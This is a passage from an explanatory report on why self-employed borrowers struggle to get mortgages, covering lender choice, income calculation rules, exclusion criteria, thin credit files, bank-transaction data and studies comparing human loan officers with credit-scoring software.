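Self-employed people in Britain find it harder than employees to get a mortgage, and the gap has barely changed over the past year. This doesn't prove that lenders' software misjudges them. Lenders may refuse self-employed applicants because this group defaults more often, because the lender has measured their income badly, or because a rule excludes them whatever they earn. A human reviewer can correct the income figure and, with enough authority, set the rule aside, but can only confirm the refusal if the risk is real.

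### Refusals and lender choice

The newest British comparison comes from MBT, a platform that checks mortgage cases against a panel of lenders. Employed applicants had 19 eligible lenders on average and self-employed applicants had 12, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Self-employed mortgage applicants have a third fewer lenders to choose from* (2026). Mortgage Soup's *Self-employed borrowers face narrower lender choice* reports that 17% of the self-employed found no eligible lender, compared with 12% of employees, down from 22% and 16% in June 2025. Access improved for both groups, but the self-employed went from being about 38% more likely than employees to find no eligible lender to about 42% more likely.

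These results come from a matching platform, before any lender has refused anyone, and they don't compare people with the same income, deposit and credit record. If self-employed clients ask for larger loans relative to their income, some of the gap would exist even if every lender assessed them perfectly. 83% of self-employed clients found a lender, so a refusal by one lender's software may depend more on which lender the applicant chose than on their ability to repay.

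Surveys show a wider gap but are less reliable. MoneyAge's *Self-employed twice as likely to experience mortgage rejection* reports a survey of 2,002 British adults for The Mortgage Lender, in which 23% of self-employed people and 12% of employees had had a mortgage application refused at some time. People who have applied more often are more likely to have been refused at least once, even if their chances were the same each time.

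Another lender, Shawbrook, found that 24% of self-employed applicants had been refused at least once, down from 45% a year earlier (Financial Reporter, *Number of self-employed applicants experiencing mortgage rejection drops significantly*). Lending policy rarely changes that fast, so much of the fall probably reflects who answered. Tuahene (2025), in *Fewer self-employed applicants face mortgage rejection but barriers persist*, lists the reasons people gave: 34% blamed their credit score, 30% an uncertain income and 28% an irregular job. The 34% can't be a share of all applicants if only 24% had ever been refused. Both lenders also seek business from people whom mainstream banks turn down.

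Official data also suggest that self-employed people have less access to mortgages, but don't prove it. The Financial Conduct Authority's consultation paper *Mortgage Rule Review* (2026) reports that about 6% of British mortgage sales in 2025 involved a self-employed borrower, although the self-employed make up about 13% of the workforce. Because the 6% includes any sale with at least one self-employed borrower, and many couples borrow together, equal access would probably produce a share above 13%. But some self-employed people own their homes outright or don't want to buy, and the data cover completed sales, not applications.

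American figures show how such comparisons can mislead. In 2016, 72.9% of self-employed households owned their homes, against 62.7% of salaried ones, according to Urban Institute figures in Inman's *Mortgage originations down among self-employed* (2019). The self-employed also had a higher median income, $66,900 against $56,100 for all workers. But a group can own more homes than average and still have trouble borrowing, especially if many of its members bought years ago. Urban Institute's *The mortgage market is not meeting the needs of self-employed workers* said the documentation that federal mortgage rules then required probably made loans harder for them to get. The CFPB has since dropped those requirements.

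None of these sources counts people who never apply. The FCA suspects that some eligible borrowers don't apply because they don't understand their credit scores, and only about one adult in ten claims to understand them very well. Refusal rates leave out self-employed people who expect to be refused and keep renting, so the published gaps may be too small.

### How lenders calculate self-employed income

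The most detailed public instructions come from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored American company that buys mortgages from lenders and sets conditions for the loans it accepts. Its *Underwriting Factors and Documentation for a Self-Employed Borrower* (2023) treats anyone who owns at least a quarter of a business as self-employed. The lender generally needs a two-year earnings history. It may accept less if the latest tax returns cover a full year of self-employment and the borrower previously earned at least as much in the same field or a similar role. A nurse who now works for herself could therefore qualify after one full tax year, though probably not if her business were a café.

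Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system requires only one year of personal tax returns if the applicant's business started at least five years before the application date. This suits applicants whose last year was good, but those whose last year was unusually bad would do better to send two years of returns.

The lender then uses taxable profit to estimate what the borrower can spend. It adds back costs that reduced the profit without using cash that year. The main one is depreciation, which spreads the price of a van or a machine over several years. Fannie Mae also allows lenders to add back losses that are not consistent and recurring, and requires them to subtract certain items, such as the part of travel and meal spending that the business couldn't deduct. Fairway's *FHA and VA Schedule C Sole Proprietor Income Calculation Worksheet*, one American lender's form for government-backed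 loans, lists similar additions line by line for two tax years.

For an invented electrician who bought a new van last year, a simplified version of such a worksheet might look like this:

| | Year before last | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable profit | 58,000 dollars | 46,000 dollars |
| Depreciation added back | 4,000 dollars | 9,000 dollars |
| Income for the loan decision | 62,000 dollars | 55,000 dollars |

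If his debt payments, including the new mortgage, come to 2,000 dollars a month, they take 52% of last year's taxable profit, 44% of last year's adjusted income and 41% of the adjusted two-year average. The choice of income measure matters because lenders often apply sharp cutoffs. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), a study of American application data, found that refusals were much more likely once debt payments exceeded half of income, whatever the applicant's race or ethnicity.

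Lenders commonly average two years' profit when it is steady or rising, and use the lower, more recent figure when it is falling. The adjustments also affect this choice. The electrician's taxable profit fell by 21%, but his adjusted income fell by only 11%. *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, a summary on Homebuyer.com, says that a fall of more than 20% can disqualify the income altogether. Fannie Mae's own page on self-employed borrowers sets no such percentage and calls for an analysis of the trend. A lender that applied the summary's figure to taxable profit might reject the electrician because he replaced his van.

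Company owners are difficult to assess for a different reason, because they can leave profit in the business. Suppose a director pays herself 12,000 pounds in salary and 25,000 in dividends, and leaves another 30,000 of profit in the company. Her income is 37,000 pounds if the lender counts only what she took out, and 67,000 if it also counts the profit she could have taken. Fannie Mae accepts money that the owner could withdraw, provided the business remains viable. One test divides current assets, excluding stock, by current liabilities, and a result of one or more is generally enough. A company with 50,000 pounds in cash and unpaid customer invoices and 40,000 in bills would pass with a result of 1.25.

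Fannie Mae's rules also require a written analysis of the income, which must cover the stability of the business and demand for its products. According to Fannie Mae's *Income Calculator* (2026), the lender can use a report from Fannie Mae's optional calculation tool instead of having a person write the analysis, but it must check the data it enters and resolve any contradictions. If the lender uses no more income than the tool calculated, Fannie Mae may agree not to hold the lender responsible for errors in the calculation. The lender therefore has a reason to stay at or below the tool's figure even when an analyst has found good evidence for a higher one.

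Freddie Mac, a similar company, has its own tool, *Income Calculator*, which handles sole traders, partnerships and one common type of small company. Freddie Mac's list of the tool's messages includes one for fluctuating income that the tool could not calculate. According to the list, lenders may use a different figure if the company's guide supports it. So even a tool designed for self-employed income leaves some irregular incomes for a person to assess.

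European rules prescribe much less. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 loan-origination guidelines, lenders should make reasonable enquiries about self-employed, seasonal and other irregular income, including the business's capacity to make a profit and third-party evidence of earnings. The guidelines contain no formula for calculating income, so two banks can follow them and calculate different incomes from the same accounts.

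The FCA says that British rules similarly let lenders consider different types of evidence over an appropriate period, and that some look at 12 months of income to even out fluctuations. Others hesitate because their systems assume a monthly income or because they can't easily verify the figures. Draft guidance would name bank deposits, past payment patterns, transaction data and professionally prepared accounts as acceptable evidence of variable income. The consultation closed on 28 July 2026, and the FCA aimed to publish its decision in the second half of the year. The changes would allow but not require lenders to adapt, and most firms the FCA spoke to expected modest effects. The FCA may consider firmer rules if lenders don't respond to legitimate demand.

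### When declared income is too low, or stated income too high

Tax accounts can understate income because of tax evasion as well as depreciation. In *Measuring Income Tax Evasion Using Bank Credit* (2016), Artavanis, Morse and Tsoutsoura reconstructed a Greek bank's household lending model to work out what income the bank believed its customers had. They estimated that 43–45% of self-employed income went unreported to the tax authority. The bank lent on its own estimate of true income.

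The study is good evidence that declared profit can be a poor measure of what someone can repay, but weaker evidence that lenders should read every file. An analyst can't find income in tax accounts if the owner left it out, and the researchers could approximate the bank's judgement with a model. Raising income estimates for a whole occupation would also be unfair to people who declare everything, because they would look richer than they are and might borrow too much. A lender that has to verify income against documents also can't properly count hidden earnings.

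Before 2008, some American mortgage lenders offered low-documentation loans, which let borrowers state their income with little or no verification. Lenders promoted these loans partly as a solution for the self-employed. In *Liar's Loan?* (2014), Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil examined loans from a large national mortgage bank. Low-documentation borrowers fell behind on payments more often than borrowers with full documentation, and the pattern suggested that many had falsified their income. Britain had similar loans, called self-certified mortgages, which the FCA counts among the poor practices of the time.

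This is a serious warning against solving the measurement problem by trusting the applicant. But self-employed borrowers may not have caused most of the damage. In *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* (2016), Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida found that most of the additional risk came from people who could have verified their income and chose not to. An employee with a payslip has little reason to pay more for a loan that doesn't require one, unless the payslip would get the application refused. The authors expected self-employed people, who had a better reason to use these loans, to find it harder to borrow once the loans disappeared.

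An applicant who explains a bad year but provides no documents like the translator's invoices is in much the same position as the borrowers who stated their own income.

### Rules that exclude people whatever their income

Measuring income well doesn't help applicants whom a rule has already excluded. The FCA found that some lenders appear to use its rulebook's definition of a "credit-impaired" customer to filter out ordinary mortgage applicants, including people whose finances have since recovered. The definition covers anyone who has had three months of arrears on an earlier loan in the last two years, or a court judgment for a debt of more than 500 pounds, a bankruptcy or a formal debt arrangement in the last three. The FCA wrote it for reporting and for loans that consolidate debts.

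A freelancer who missed payments during a three-month illness two years ago could fall under this rule even with two good years of accounts. The FCA observes that credit files can omit the reasons for missed payments, such as a life event or financial abuse by a partner. It proposes to state explicitly that the definition doesn't establish that a loan is unaffordable. Lenders could still set their own risk limits, but would need evidence to justify different outcomes for particular groups.

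Failing such a rule is expensive even for applicants who find another lender. In 2025 the median rate on mortgages to credit-impaired borrowers was 6.44%, against 4.33% for others. On a 200,000-pound mortgage, the difference comes to about 4,200 pounds in the first year. Some of that covers extra risk, since people with recent arrears probably default more often. These rates aren't specific to the self-employed, whose loan terms the FCA doesn't report separately.

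Minimum trading periods similarly exclude new businesses. A lender that requires two years of accounts rejects everyone in their first two years of business. Fannie Mae makes an exception for people who stay in their field, which shows that a rule can distinguish them from other new business owners without a reviewer's discretion. Whether a minimum period misjudges applicants depends on how new businesses repay, which a lender won't learn if it never accepts them.

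### Whether the self-employed are really riskier

Some self-employed applicants are surely riskier borrowers than employees who earn the same amount in a year. Suppose an employee receives 3,000 euros every month, a self-employed applicant receives between 1,000 and 5,000, and both have fixed costs of 2,500. The employee can always cover these costs, but the self-employed applicant's income will sometimes fall short. Unless she has savings for those months, she may miss a payment even though she could easily afford the loan over the year. Illness, a lost client or a slow season can also reduce her income, and she has no employer to limit the loss.

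But part of this risk comes from the monthly instalment. The FCA wants to make clear that lenders may agree quarterly or other regular payments, which would suit people whose income is irregular. A contractor whose clients pay every three months would be a safer borrower if he repaid quarterly, even on the same income. Where such a schedule would work, it is hard to justify refusing him because his income doesn't arrive monthly.

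The FCA reports that over 99% of British mortgages granted since 2014 are on track. This figure covers only approved applicants, so it can't show whether lenders overestimate the risk of those they refuse.

*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a bank could keep misjudging a group of borrowers. In the model, two groups are equally profitable on average, but a mainstream bank overestimates how much profits from one of them vary. Because the bank must keep the chance of a large loss below a limit, usually 1% or 5%, it refuses that group. It therefore learns nothing about how the group's members repay and never corrects its estimate. A lender whose higher interest rate absorbs more risk serves them instead.

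With profits that follow a bell curve, a simplified version of the bank's test for one group is

*average profit − 1.645 × standard deviation ≥ the worst acceptable result*

when the permitted chance of a larger loss is 5%. Suppose the average profit is 5 and the bank can accept a loss of 10. If the true standard deviation is 8, the left side is about −8 and the bank should lend. If the bank believes that it is 12, the left side is about −15 and the bank refuses. Its estimate of the average was right all along.

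The model is about racial groups and contains no data on actual lending. It fits some self-employed applicants well, because lenders worry about this kind of variation, but fits the self-employed as a whole less well, because banks already lend to many of them and see how they repay. A trap is more likely for a narrow group, such as couriers with a single year of platform earnings.

In the model, a small, temporary guarantee lets the bank make enough loans to learn the true risk. Individual review could also help a lender learn some of this, because each time an analyst approves a loan the software would refuse, the lender sees how one such borrower repays. The lender would have to interpret these results cautiously, since analysts choose the strongest cases and the borrowers they approve may repay better than the rest of the group would.

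### Thin files and noisy scores

A recent migrant or a young freelancer with few past debts has a different problem, because the score contains less information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit records contain less useful data and much less because of how the models used that data. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals.

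Imprecision hurts good borrowers because a sensible lender pulls an uncertain estimate towards the average. Suppose the average applicant has an 8% risk of default, one applicant's true risk is 2%, and the lender refuses anyone above 5%. If a long record lets the lender give her own history 90% weight and the average 10%, it estimates her risk at 2.6% and approves her. If a thin file justifies only 40% weight on her history, the estimate is 5.6% and the lender refuses her. A risky applicant with a thin file gains from the same effect, since the lender underestimates his risk.

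When an applicant has a thin credit file, a better model wouldn't help much, and neither would an analyst who looked at the same file. The lender needs more evidence, such as a foreign credit record, rent payments or a letter from a previous bank. An individual review is useful here if it leads someone to ask for this evidence.

Blattner and Nelson also used a method that would suit research on the self-employed. They used a bank's expansion of lending in lower-income areas to estimate default rates among borrowers close to the approval cutoff. These rates were one to six percentage points higher than the average for each group of borrowers. Minority and other borrowers near the cutoff defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% and 6.3%. So the lender wasn't holding minority applicants to a noticeably stricter risk standard, even though noisy scores made it harder to identify the good borrowers among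 them.

If, among borrowers who were only just approved, the self-employed defaulted clearly less often than employees, that would be strong evidence that lenders hold the self-employed to too strict a standard. Published comparisons of these default rates are hard to find. Without them, the British gap in lender choice could reflect either caution justified by risk or many mistaken refusals.

Data on actual migrants are even scarcer. One large British lender told the FCA that fewer than 1% of its mortgage applications involved income in a foreign currency. That figure includes people who live in Northern Ireland and work across the border, and leaves out migrants who earn pounds.

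### Gig workers and parents on leave

The FCA lists gig workers, contractors, locums and seasonal workers among the groups that the mortgage market serves poorly. Its sales data show whether a borrower is self-employed, but not whether their income is irregular. A dentist with an established practice and a courier who works for three apps may both be recorded as self-employed, while an employee on a zero-hours contract is not. An average for the self-employed could therefore hide much worse results for gig workers.

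No comparable refusal rate seems to exist for parents on leave either, since leave is temporary and official lending data don't record it. Lenders can still write a sensible rule for these applicants. Fannie Mae lets them count the normal salary of a borrower who will return to work by the date of the first mortgage payment. If she will return later, they must use the lower of her leave income and her normal pay, though they can supplement it with her savings. Software could apply this rule with only a return date.

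A self-employed parent on leave has no employer to confirm her return date or salary, and once she returns she must find work before she earns anything. Her past accounts and new bookings are the best evidence available, so she has a much stronger case for individual review than an employee with a letter from the personnel department.

### Work status and unlawful discrimination

A lender that treats freelancers worse than employees usually breaks no discrimination law, because work status isn't a protected characteristic. Sex is, so the lender may break the law if it treats self-employed women worse than self-employed men with the same finances. Researchers need to make both comparisons to tell these cases apart, but the figures on lender choice only compare freelancers with employees.

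Racial disadvantage can also combine with the disadvantage of being self-employed. *The Sorted Effects Method* (2015) reanalysed Boston mortgage applications from 1990 to estimate how much being Black raised each applicant's chance of refusal. The effect ranged from close to zero to about 15 percentage points. The most affected tenth of applicants were more likely than the least affected to be self-employed, and to have high debts, bad credit scores or other weaknesses.

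One explanation is that racial bias matters most in borderline cases. Strong applications pass and hopeless ones fail whatever the applicant's race, while irregular income leaves more room for judgement. These decisions are over 35 years old and are weak evidence about today's software. They are still a reason to be cautious about human discretion, since in 1990 people made many of the decisions that lenders have since automated.

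### Bank-transaction data as an automated remedy

If tax accounts are late and misleading, a lender could look at the applicant's bank account instead. With her permission, software can download months of transactions and estimate her income and spending. In Britain and the EU this usually works through open banking, a system that lets customers share account data with other companies.

In *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), FinRegLab, an American research organisation, analysed data from six non-bank lenders. Where the two could be compared, account data predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and combining them often worked better than using either alone. This is most promising for people with little credit history, who may have years of regular rent payments but no loans. The study covered only these lenders and mostly small loans, so it doesn't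 establish that account data would work as well for a 25-year mortgage.

British work in 2026 has dealt more with whether lenders can rely on the data than with how borrowers repay. In June the FCA brought together around 80 participants from banks, technology firms, consumer organisations and other bodies to discuss shared financial data in mortgage lending. Mondaq's *Open Finance Meets Mortgages* reports their main conclusion, that access to more data is a smaller obstacle than getting data that are accurate, current, standardised and acceptable to lenders as evidence. Participants wanted lenders to recognise verified rent payments consistently, which might require a legal obligation. It is also unsettled who pays if a lender relies on shared data that turn out to be wrong. The event produced proposals but no lending results.

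Transactions also need interpretation. Suppose a courier receives 3,200 euros a month, spends 900 on his van and fuel, and will owe 300 in tax. He has about 2,000 to live on. Software that treats every deposit as income would overstate this by 60%, and income was overstated in the pre-2008 loans too. If he pays for fuel from a second account that he didn't share, even software that deducts his expenses will get the figure wrong. Transfers between his own accounts, a loan from his brother and cash tips cause similar errors.

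Better software can handle many of these cases, and may handle some that seemed to need a human reader earlier in the translator's story. With two years of transactions, a lender could distinguish between a sudden stop in one client's regular payments and a gap filled by parental benefit, without opening an invoice. Software would have more difficulty with anything that hasn't reached the account yet, such as a contract the translator signed last week, and with a large client who stopped paying because the project had ended as planned.

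## Whether human reviewers make better and fairer lending decisions than the model

Human reviewers can learn facts that are missing from account data, but they may also be tired, biased or behind on a target, and the resulting mistakes could outweigh the value of those facts. Researchers have compared people with software at lenders in the United States and Asia, and in experiments with bank staff. People mostly did worse than the software when both used the same data, but did better in some cases where they had information the software lacked.

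### Human underwriters and software compared

The largest experiment took place at one of the ten biggest car lenders in the United States. In 2013 the company introduced software that could decide applications alone, but it also kept its human underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. Each application went at random to the software or an underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

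The differences above are relative. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 slides, which describe about two million applications and 140,000 resulting loans, profit was 26.4% on loans underwritten by humans and 2.7 percentage points higher on loans underwritten by software. The default rate was 1.6 points lower with the software, which, combined with the relative difference, implies that more than a fifth of all the loans defaulted. This was a risky market, unlike most German consumer lending.

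Some of the extra profit came from the software's interest rates, which were 0.44 percentage points higher. Borrowers would not consider that a better decision. But the higher rates don't explain why fewer borrowers defaulted, because higher interest makes a loan harder to repay.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the underwriters' interests differed from the lender's. The company competes with other lenders for loans from car dealers, and it places restrictions on high-risk borrowers who want to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wants to win the deal can offer such a borrower a loan just below that limit at an attractive rate. Human-underwritten loans just below 125% did go to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

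The other explanation is complexity, which the researchers measured by how far off a prediction of default was likely to be. Human underwriters did as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. This seems to weaken the case for human review, because thin credit files and low incomes tend to make a loan complex in this sense.

But these underwriters handled applications from dealerships and did not read two years of accounts. The paper's online appendix describes guidelines for how they should value factors such as credit score and income. Applying a guideline to a score is doing by hand what the software does. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against that kind of manual underwriting, but much weaker evidence about individual review of an applicant's documents.

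*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 paper by Liu in which a model also outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender. The officers used fewer of the available facts than the model and gave more weight to the most striking ones.

The software's advantage may not last when conditions change. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, suggests that human underwriters protect lenders against shocks missing from a model's training data. Khoei compared American car loans on either side of the credit scores at which lenders switch from mostly human to mostly automated underwriting. Automated underwriting did better in stable times, but human underwriters did better after the pandemic began.

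### Officers who could change the software's result

Most proposals for human review would keep the software and let a person correct it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 companies that offered trade credit, a form of lending in which business customers pay for goods later. The companies used a platform whose software scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. A random half of the companies received a slider, preset to the recommended limit, that they could move to reflect their own knowledge.

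The companies with the slider saw larger improvements in their customers' payment behavior and later credit scores. The gains in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for other firms. Upward adjustments were on average much larger than downward ones, so the companies may have found the slider most useful for customers the software had underrated.

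But where companies competed hard for a customer, those given discretion through the slider ended up with both worse credit risks and more orders. Costello and colleagues think that some companies knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. They also warn that their experiment was short and that trade credit may differ from other lending. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

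The software has little data on a recent migrant with a thin credit file, just as it has little on the opaque firms. But a supplier may have dealt with its customer for years, while staff at the migrant's new bank may have no more information than the software.

The lender that Chen and colleagues studied comes closer to having a person consider every application. This Chinese company lends to small-business owners, and from 2021 to mid-2023 its software made every decision alone. Then regulators capped interest rates, and the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough. The software refused so many applicants that the business suffered, so the company hired loan officers. An officer now receives the software's recommendation, meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision.

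The researchers analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. For each loan, the researchers estimated what the company would have earned on the software's suggested terms and compared it with the actual profit. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, but some very bad results left their average profit about 0.5% of the loan amount below the software's.

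Officers' results varied a good deal with the circumstances. The table converts some of the paper's estimates into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that relatives would support the borrower | +0.86 |
| Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.52 |
| Officer approved the loan in one of the busiest hours | −0.24 |
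| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.63 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.68 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.05 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.39 |

The notes on lawsuits show how soft information can help. One officer recorded that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. A pending lawsuit usually suggests risk, so a record showing only that the case exists would count against this client. A half-hour conversation was enough to correct that impression, even though the software used more than 20,000 variables.

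Some of the losses came from incentives. Officers who approve more loans are likely to earn larger bonuses, and a screen in their meeting room showed each officer's progress in real time. In July 2024 the company began giving the default rate of an officer's loans the same weight as the number of approvals. After that, soft information added more to profit, and shared origins and Friday afternoons did less damage. But fatigue did more damage, perhaps because officers were thinking harder about each case.

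These figures don't show whether the officers were right to override refusals. When the software would have refused a loan, the researchers estimated the software's profit as if it had made the loan on its own terms. They didn't compare the officer's loan with making no loan, although a second calculation using the average interest rate on other loans gave similar patterns. They report that loans made by overriding a refusal earned less than loans that both the officer and the software approved.

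### Whether officers trust the software too much

Loan officers can err by overriding the software too rarely, which is automation bias, or too often. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied both errors in a field experiment on loan applications, varying how much information the evaluators had and whether the software disclosed its reasoning. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or software alone.

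In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Lu explained that the gain came from a small number of corrections. The software was already very accurate, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators corrected it most successfully when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, an officer might recheck a refusal if the software listed both a long, clean repayment history and a high risk of missed payments. Showing evaluators the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with the software, but it made their overrides more accurate.

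The interview's introduction says that officers did better when encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically. This could mislead readers, because the experiment varied the information and the explanations, and Lu rejects constant scepticism. A bank that simply told its analysts to challenge more refusals might get worse decisions.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the software's explanations. If this applies to self-employed borrowers, the reviewer should see the borrower's accounts together with the reason for the refusal.

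However, more detail from the software doesn't always help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan specialists assess simplified versions of real applications and paid them ten cents for each correct decision. Some saw the software's score as a probability, while others saw only whether it was above or below a threshold. With a 50% threshold, specialists were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without software, while those who saw the probability were only about 2 points more accurate than those without it.

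In this experiment, the specialists' judgement added nothing to the prediction once the software's score was known, so they gained little by departing from it. This may not apply to an analyst who has the applicant's invoices. The simple signal would also be of little use to a reviewer who sees only refusals, because it would be the same in every file. That reviewer needs to know which figure caused the refusal and by how much the applicant missed the threshold.

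In these experiments, the Chinese officers often overrode the software and many of the loan specialists relied on it too little, which is not what the usual warnings about automation bias would suggest. But all of them had to decide whether to lend, which is less dull than checking refusals for errors. If 94 of every 100 refusals are correct, as in the earlier cost example, a reviewer who confirms every refusal without reading it is right 94% of the time and may never find out about the six mistakes.

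In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model and a field experiment with 181 recruiters to study how the accuracy of software affects the people who use it. As the software becomes more accurate, people have less reason to make an effort, and the decisions they make with it can get worse. A lender could counter this by mixing files with known errors into the reviewer's work and checking whether the reviewer finds them.

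### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

The main evidence on fairness comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, about half of whom worked in banking.

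In the first of the experiment's three stages, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. For the lending part, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth 4.30 euros, which an investment then tripled to 300. Applicants could return any amount to the lender, and on average they returned 108 units.

Next, the researchers trained two models for lending and two for hiring. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Finally, the professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. The researchers told them whether following the advice could lead them to discriminate. The bankers' pay depended on how much a chosen applicant returned.

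The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant the model clearly rated higher only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without software, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality gap remained. The generic model was strongly biased towards men, and professionals using it discriminated against women. Its bias towards Germans also worked against Italian applicants.

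Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected good advice but were still influenced by bad advice, and their own preferences affected their choices just as much with software as without it. Human oversight therefore failed to remove the discriminatory model's bias and added the overseers' own bias.

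The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. A bank analyst with the same attitude would probably apply a 35% cap to the translator's loan even after finding her equipment invoice, unless the bank had said such evidence could change the income figure.

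The experiment doesn't show how well people read documents, because the professionals knew the same six facts about each applicant as the generic model and couldn't ask questions. The repayment game measured whether people chose to return money they had, whereas lenders often refuse freelancers because they doubt the freelancers will have the money. Choosing the better of two applicants is also a different task from deciding whether one applicant can afford a loan.

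Some evidence suggests that a better-designed review can reduce bias. In the microloan experiment, Lu and Zhang found that extensive information combined with the software's explanations reduced gender bias among evaluators. The European result may differ because evaluators there had only six facts, which left them little besides a general impression to weigh against the software's advice.

### How an override can harm the people it should protect

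Some lenders might ask for human judgement only when the software is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of doing this under British law. In selective abstention, the loan officer decides without seeing the uncertain prediction, while in selective friction the officer sees it with a warning that it is uncertain. The paper's credit example is a legal analysis of hypothetical decisions and contains no lending data.

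They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the estimated probability of default, its entropy in bits is

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 50%. A lender that set the warning at 0.9 bits would flag applicants with an estimated risk between about 32% and 68%. But if the lender refuses everyone above 10%, an applicant with an 11% risk only just fails, and her entropy is 0.5 bits, so the lender would not flag her case. It would do better to flag cases close to its own cutoff, or cases where it has little data.

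Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about cases where the software would approve an applicant but shows a warning that the prediction is uncertain, and the officer becomes cautious and refuses. If members of an ethnic minority have less complete credit histories, they will trigger more warnings and may be refused in this way more often. A measure the lender introduced to protect them would then lead to more refusals.

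The opposite override, from refusal to approval, should help the same people when the software refused them for lack of data. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They cite research by Angelova and others to show that most lender overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. But that research appears to concern bail decisions, not lending, since Dreyfuss and Hoong cite the same group's work for a scale of pretrial risk. It is a reason to check who benefits from overrides, but it doesn't show what loan officers do.

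The legal argument doesn't depend on that research. Under British law, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group must be proportionate. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention might not meet this requirement because it would send some groups to manual review more often, where they would wait longer and depend more on the individual officer. They consider friction easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still sees the model's prediction.

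Lenders that plan to refer thin files to analysts should take this objection seriously, since recent migrants could wait longer than other applicants for an answer. The objection is weaker if analysts review only applications that the software would otherwise refuse. A two-day wait is worse than an immediate approval, but not obviously worse than an immediate refusal. Analysts also couldn't turn down anyone the software had approved, as in the proposal to read every refusal.

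### Why the results differ

The studies tested human judgement under very different conditions.

| Study | What people knew beyond the model's data | How people and software worked together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Probably little | A person or the software decided | People did worse, especially on complex loans |
| Costello and colleagues | Their own experience of the customer | People could move a preset limit | Better credit risk for very opaque firms |
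| Chen and colleagues | What they learned in a half-hour meeting | People saw the recommendation, then decided | About even, with large variation |
| Wang and colleagues | Limited or rich information | People and software evaluated together | Better than either alone |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Nothing that improved the prediction | Most people saw a score or a yes/no signal | A yes/no signal at 50% worked best |
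| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing | Most people saw graded advice | Following the advice would usually have paid more |

Differences in what reviewers knew seem to explain much of the pattern. Reviewers helped most when they knew the customer, spoke to the applicant or could see a reason to doubt the software, and least when they reinterpreted numbers the software already had. This supports having people review documents, but not sending the same score to a second person for approval.

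Incentives probably matter nearly as much, and they may work differently in a review of refusals. The American underwriters wanted to win deals and the Chinese officers wanted to approve more loans, so both groups had reasons to be too generous. A bank analyst who reviews refusals and fears blame for a bad loan might be too strict, and neither study would show this.

The type of loan limits what a reviewer can do. The Chinese company's officers approved loans averaging about 160,000 yuan, enough to justify a meeting with each applicant. A loan for a washing machine is too small to justify a half-hour meeting. An error in the income figure matters more for a personal loan, which depends entirely on the borrower's income, than for a car loan, where the lender can sell the vehicle.

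Seeing the software's result first may also affect a reviewer's decision. Costello's companies started from a slider that already showed the software's limit, and the Chinese officers read the software's report before they met the applicant. Either group could have stayed too close to the software's figure because they saw it first. The American underwriters decided in place of the software, but they also lacked other advantages, so their results don't show whether judging first is better. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having a reviewer calculate the applicant's income before seeing the software's result.

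### Why wrongful refusals stay invisible

The field studies of actual lending have the same gap as lenders' own records, which cover repayment only on approved loans.

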